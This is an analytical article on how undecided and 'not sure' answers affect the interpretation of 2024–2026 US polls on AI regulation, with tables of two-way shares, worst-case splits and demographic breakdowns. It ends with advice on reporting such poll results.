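In the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 survey, the "not sure" share was highest for a proposal that hardly anyone would have known. The proposal was to create an independent foundation that could raise private money for the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that housed the government's AI Safety Institute. Among respondents, 43% supported the idea, 18% opposed it and 39% were not sure.

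The "not sure" share can be high even when a question doesn't mention an unfamiliar institution. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked in July whether AI posed a serious threat to America's national security. Of those surveyed, 41% said yes, 23% said no and 36% were not sure. The question is short and has no jargon, but answering it requires a prediction that experts dispute. Anyone who saw a moderate threat also had to choose between "yes", "no" and "not sure". In the same survey, only 19% were unsure whether AI gives more power to technology companies or to the people who use it.

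The share of people who are unsure or have no opinion can vary widely within a single survey. In Morning Consult's December 2025 survey of 1,800 registered voters, 9% were unsure how much they trusted the Trump administration to regulate AI, and 18% were unsure whether states should be able to pass AI laws. But 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, compared with 18% for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. People can more easily judge a president they have watched for years than an AI executive.

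| Subject | Poll | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A private foundation to support NIST | AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | 39% |
| Whether AI seriously threatens national security | Napolitan News Service, July 2025 | 36% |
| A range of policies for a second Trump term | Robertson, July 2024 | 29% |
| State AI laws | Morning Consult, December 2025 | 18% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 14% |
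| Safety rules or faster development | Gallup, 2025 | 11% |
| Whether AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | about 1% |
| Protecting the public or promoting innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | under 1% |

The AP-NORC figure is the share left after subtracting the three answers that the Los Angeles Times reported. Quinnipiac University (2026) also had very few undecided respondents in March, when 1% didn't say how much they knew about AI. That question is easy to answer because respondents only have to describe themselves. In September, about 5% of Quinnipiac's respondents took neither side on the harder question of safety standards.

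### Whether Fox offered a way out

Interviewers for the May 2026 Fox News poll almost certainly did not read "don't know" aloud as an option. Fox News doesn't state this, but its questionnaire puts "(Don't know)" in parentheses, as it does "(Depends)" and "(Neither)". Pollsters conventionally use parentheses for answers that interviewers record but don't read aloud. Several questions also include an instruction for interviewers to respond to "both" or "neither" with "Well, if you had to pick".

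About a quarter of Fox's respondents, 258 of 1,002, answered online, where no interviewer could press them. If the web version had listed "don't know", some of them would surely have chosen it, but at most five people in the whole sample gave no opinion on whether to put the public or innovation first. This is similar to the result for the half of Elkjær and Wlezien's sample who could avoid answering only by skipping the question.

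Fox's older results show that the undecided share can jump while the question stays the same. The share who didn't know whether they approved of Trump's handling of inflation rose from 2% in March 2025 to 8% in April, and was 2% again in June. Over the same period, it went from 1% to 7% and then 2% on the economy, and from 1% to 5% and back to 1% on border security. Voters are unlikely to have become less sure about all three subjects in the same month. Fox gives no reason for the jump, but a temporary change in how interviewers handled hesitant respondents would explain it.

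Comparing Fox's figures directly with Gallup's is risky because Fox's poll had no "not sure" option. In Fox's May poll, 19% put innovation first, compared with 9% in Gallup's survey who put speed first. But the 11% who were unsure in Gallup's survey would have had to choose a priority in Fox's. The questions also differed, so there is no way to tell how much of the 10-point gap comes from the missing option.

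### Leaving out the undecided

The two-way share is an option's share among people who chose a side. In January 2025, 73% chose standards and 7% chose no regulation, so the two-way share for standards was 73/80, or 91%. In June 2026, the figures were 78% and 8%, and the two-way share was again 91%. Since support among people with an opinion did not change, the 5-point rise in the overall percentage choosing standards came entirely from the smaller undecided share.

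| Option, with its alternative | January 2025 | Two-way share | June 2026 | Two-way share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards over no regulation | 73% to 7% | 91% | 78% to 8% | 91% |
| Temporary ban over no regulation | 48% to 18% | 73% | 63% to 17% | 79% |
| Standards over temporary ban | 58% to 20% | 74% | 66% to 21% | 76% |
| Making the federal AI testing office permanent, over not doing so | 56% to 12% | 82% | 64% to 17% | 79% |
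| Keeping AI from enemies over freedom to innovate | 52% to 27% | 66% | 71% to 17% | 81% |

The federal testing office is the AI Safety Institute in the first survey and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the second. Support for writing it into law rose by 8 points and opposition by 5, but support fell slightly as a share of those who took a side. The majority in favor therefore appears to grow if the undecided are counted and to shrink if they are left out.

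For the ban, both the balance of opinion and the share of undecided people changed. If 34% had still been unsure in June 2026, and the rest had divided as they did that month, 52% would have supported the ban (79% of the remaining 66%). So about 4 points of the 15-point rise came from a change in the balance of opinion and 11 from fewer undecided people. Doing the calculation in the opposite order gives 5 and 10. Support among people with an opinion rose by 6 points, slightly more than its margin of error of about 5.4.

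The last row would show a large rise even if the undecided share had stayed the same. Its two-way share, which removes the effect of changes in the undecided group, increased by 15 points, probably because the Institute added America's strategic advantage to the winning option. Two-way shares can't correct for a change in the question.

### Why fewer people were unsure in 2026

The undecided share fell by 4 to 15 points on all seven questions that the Institute asked in similar form in both surveys. A decline across such different subjects suggests a change in who answered, or in how the Institute processed the answers, at least as much as it suggests new thinking about any one policy.

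The AIPI crosstabs support this. In June 2026, 16% of Trump's 2024 voters and 10% of Harris's were unsure about standards, compared with 32% of people who had voted for neither. This last group supplied 245 of the 1,007 interviews, but weighting reduced it to about 7% of the sample, since the survey was meant to represent likely voters. Suppose it made up a third instead, which is closer to the share of eligible Americans who didn't vote in 2024. With the other two groups also at a third each, the undecided share would have been

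(16% + 10% + 32%)/3 ≈ 19%.

That is nearly the 20% of January 2025. The same calculation for the ban gives 23%, well below the 34% in the earlier survey, so nonvoters can't account for the whole decline. The Institute doesn't report how many nonvoters were in its 2025 sample.

The Institute's new weighting for attention checks may have contributed, since "not sure" is a quick choice for someone who isn't reading. More news about AI may also have helped some people make up their minds. Separating these causes would require a survey that asked the same people twice.

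### If every undecided person joined the other side

Calculating two-way shares means assuming that undecided people would divide like everyone else. A stricter test adds all of them to the smaller side. If the other option still leads, it would lead however the undecided divided. In a question with two options, an option passes this test whenever its published share is above 50%.

The last column of the table shows how many of the undecided would have to choose the less popular side to produce a tie.

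| Result | Published figures, with undecided last | Worst case | Needed for a tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety rules over faster development (Gallup, 2025) | 80–9–11 | 80–20 | impossible |
| Standards over no regulation (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 78–8–14 | 78–22 | impossible |
| Standards over no regulation (AI Policy Institute, January 2025) | 73–7–20 | 73–27 | impossible |
| Ban over no regulation (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 63–17–19 | 63–36 | impossible |
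| More oversight over faster progress (Demand Progress, 2025) | 54–23–23 | 54–46 | impossible |
| Limits on AI, after questions about China (America's New Majority Project, 2024) | 50–33–17 | 50–50 | 100% |
| Ban over no regulation (AI Policy Institute, January 2025) | 48–18–34 | 48–52 | 94% |
| Pausing AI over continuing (Politico, 2026) | 48–31–22 | 48–53 | 89% |
| Export controls over subsidies and limited regulation (AI Policy Institute, January 2025) | 45–25–30 | 45–55 | 83% |
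| AI seriously threatens national security (Napolitan News Service, 2025) | 41–23–36 | 41–59 | 75% |

The large majorities for safety rules all hold even if every "not sure" answer is counted against them. The ban's lead in January 2025 would disappear under the same count, but that scenario is far-fetched. Nearly everyone who was unsure would have had to prefer no regulation, an option that only 18% chose. If the unsure respondents had split evenly, the ban would have won by 65% to 35%.

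Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment gives a rough idea of how undecided people answer when they have to choose. Offering "don't know" removed 15% of the answers and moved the balance by about 1 point. That would happen if the people who took the option would otherwise have split about 62% to 38% in favor of the more popular side. The estimate is imprecise and comes from eight topics that didn't include AI, but that split is much closer to the two-way share than to the worst case.

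The July 2024 question offered several policies for a second Trump administration. In total, 67% chose either the strictest rules or the middle option, which also included safety rules, and 29% were unsure. Even if everyone who was unsure had wanted to remove every regulation, only 33% would have chosen that policy. But the unsure respondents could have changed which policy came first. If two-thirds of them had chosen the strictest rules and the rest the middle option, the two would have tied at 48%.

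Sampling error can still matter when an option passes this test. In January 2025, 52% put keeping AI from America's enemies ahead of freedom to innovate, so that option would have led 52% to 48% even if everyone who was not sure had chosen the other one. But the margin of error was 3.5 points, so the true share could have been below half.

### Who answers "not sure"

On all 25 questions about AI in the Institute's June 2026 survey, women were more likely than men to answer "not sure", as were people without a four-year degree compared with graduates. Independents were usually the most unsure of the three party groups. Republicans were somewhat more often unsure than Democrats, but the gap was mostly small.

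These are the figures for mandatory standards against no regulation:

| Group | Standards | No regulation | Not sure | Two-way share for standards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 82% | 7% | 11% | 92% |
| Independents | 74% | 8% | 18% | 90% |
| Republicans | 77% | 9% | 14% | 90% |
| Men | 80% | 10% | 11% | 89% |
| Women | 76% | 7% | 18% | 92% |
| Four-year degree | 83% | 7% | 10% | 92% |
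| No four-year degree | 74% | 9% | 17% | 89% |
| Ages 18–34 | 75% | 8% | 18% | 90% |
| Ages 35–49 | 71% | 12% | 17% | 86% |
| Ages 50–64 | 79% | 9% | 12% | 90% |
| Ages 65 and older | 84% | 4% | 11% | 95% |

Support for standards appears 4 points higher among men than women, but it is almost 3 points higher among women once "not sure" answers are excluded. The gap reverses because women were more likely to answer "not sure". Both gaps are within their margins of error, so the safest conclusion is that men and women who had an opinion favored standards at about the same rate.

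We can't tell from the education pattern whether "not sure" mostly indicates a missing opinion or a lack of effort. Krosnick's team found that the least educated respondents were the most drawn to a no-opinion option, and attributed this to the mental work of answering. But people with less education may also have heard less about AI. Elkjær and Wlezien point out that both theories predict that less educated respondents will choose a no-opinion option more often.

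Younger people were more often unsure than older people about standards, and the difference was wider on some other questions. When asked whether keeping AI from enemies or freedom to innovate mattered more, 22% of people under 35 were unsure, compared with 6% of those 65 and older. Part of the apparent age gap in support for safety policies therefore comes from younger people being unsure more often. But even among people who chose a side, the oldest group was the most likely to favor standards.

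### Whether dropping them tilts the party comparison

Leaving out people who answered "not sure" shifts the gaps between the parties slightly, and nearly always toward Republicans. On the question of standards versus no regulation, the Democratic lead over Republicans shrinks from 5 points to less than 3. The June survey had nine safety questions on which the parties can be compared, and the gap moved toward Republicans by 1 to 5 points on eight of them. On the ninth, about the temporary ban, it stayed at 17 points.

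Excluding "not sure" answers matters most for the choice between AI safety review and AI opportunity. Democrats chose review by 74% to 18% and Republicans by 62% to 23%, and the 12-point gap in support for review exceeds its margin of error. Among those who took a side, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose review. That gap is about 7.5 points before rounding, which is within its margin of about 9. Some of the party difference therefore came from Republicans who were unsure rather than from those who wanted less review.

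Leaving out the "not sure" answers changes the figures more for independents. They were 8 points behind Democrats on standards with those answers included, but only 2 points behind without them. Pollsters who describe independents as lukewarm about safety rules may be describing people who hadn't decided.

The raw share is better for judging how much of a group already backs a policy. A Republican who is unsure about safety review has not endorsed it, and a politician who needs that person's support still has to win it. The two-way share is better for judging whether people with opinions differ.

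### How to report the results

Groeneman (2011), in *Some Reflections on "Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls"*, wrote that pollsters often overlook people without opinions or treat them too casually. He suggested first judging whether nearly everyone in a survey can be expected to have a view on the subject already. Most adults probably have a view on whether AI is moving too fast, but few would have one on a foundation for NIST.

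In January 2025, 48% of respondents chose a temporary ban on larger AI systems, 18% chose no regulation of developers, and 34% were not sure. This could accurately be reported as "less than half want a ban" or "nearly three-quarters of those with an opinion want a ban". A report on a two-way choice should give all three figures, so that readers can work out the split among those with an opinion and the split if everyone who was unsure had chosen the less popular option.

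The report should also quote the answer options and say whether respondents were offered "not sure." For Fox's poll, readers have to infer this from parentheses. Pollsters could make it clear by printing the answer list exactly as respondents saw or heard it.
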